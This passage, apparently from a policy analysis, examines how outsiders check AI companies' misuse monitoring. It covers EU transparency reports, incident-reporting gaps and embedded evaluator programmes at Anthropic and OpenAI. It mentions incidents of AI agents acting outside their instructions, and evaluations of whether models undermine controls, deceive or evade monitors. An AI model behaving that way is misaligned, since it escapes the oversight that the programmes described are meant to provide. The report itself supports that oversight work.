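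The EU's Digital Services Act, an older law, comes closer to covering everyday enforcement because it requires online services to publish figures on how they moderate content and handle complaints. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers the company's detection systems, user reports and action against accounts. The report applies only to certain features of Claude.ai, and Anthropic compiles the figures itself.

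The incident rules leave out most of what a user might want to know. Reportable incidents would seldom include a fraud ring that monitors missed for a year, or thousands of wrongful bans. The Frontier Model Forum would make sharing information about false alarms voluntary, so companies could keep those errors to themselves.

### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outsiders work inside their offices. A series of incidents in which AI agents had acted outside their instructions prompted and shaped these arrangements.

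Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, would have access similar to an employee's. Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian report on the arrangement, adds that six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

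METR's first report from this period, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Under the arrangement, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers at least know that evidence is missing, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

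The same terms could be a bigger obstacle in a study of misuse, because the evidence consists largely of what customers typed, and Anthropic can have customer data removed. METR could still publish totals and error rates if it decided to look at them.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners. Their work so far concerns the models:

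- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.

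The first phase covers only models "during training and internal use", according to OpenAI's summary, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It therefore excludes customers' misuse of released models. METR and OpenAI also plan another test of OpenAI's monitors, but that test is part of the same work on misbehaving models.

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and researchers complained that the programme fell well short of it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.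 OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Transluce accepts that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment from OpenAI, and it will report which requests for access the company refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

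The arrangement most relevant to misuse is Anthropic's partnership with the consultancy Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists testing model safeguards as part of Accenture's work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. That money could pay for a lot of testing, but it also gives Accenture a commercial relationship to protect. The tests can show whether a safeguard withstands attack, but not whether investigators ban the right people.

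To check a provider's decisions, an assessor would need random samples of banned accounts and of flags that staff dismissed, and the right to publish how often it disagreed with the staff. The first sample would show whether honest users are losing their accounts, and the second might contain another case like Tumbler Ridge. The review would also let more strangers read private conversations, including some by people who had done nothing wrong. That intrusion would be small compared with the monitoring itself if the assessor reviewed only a few thousand cases with the names removed.
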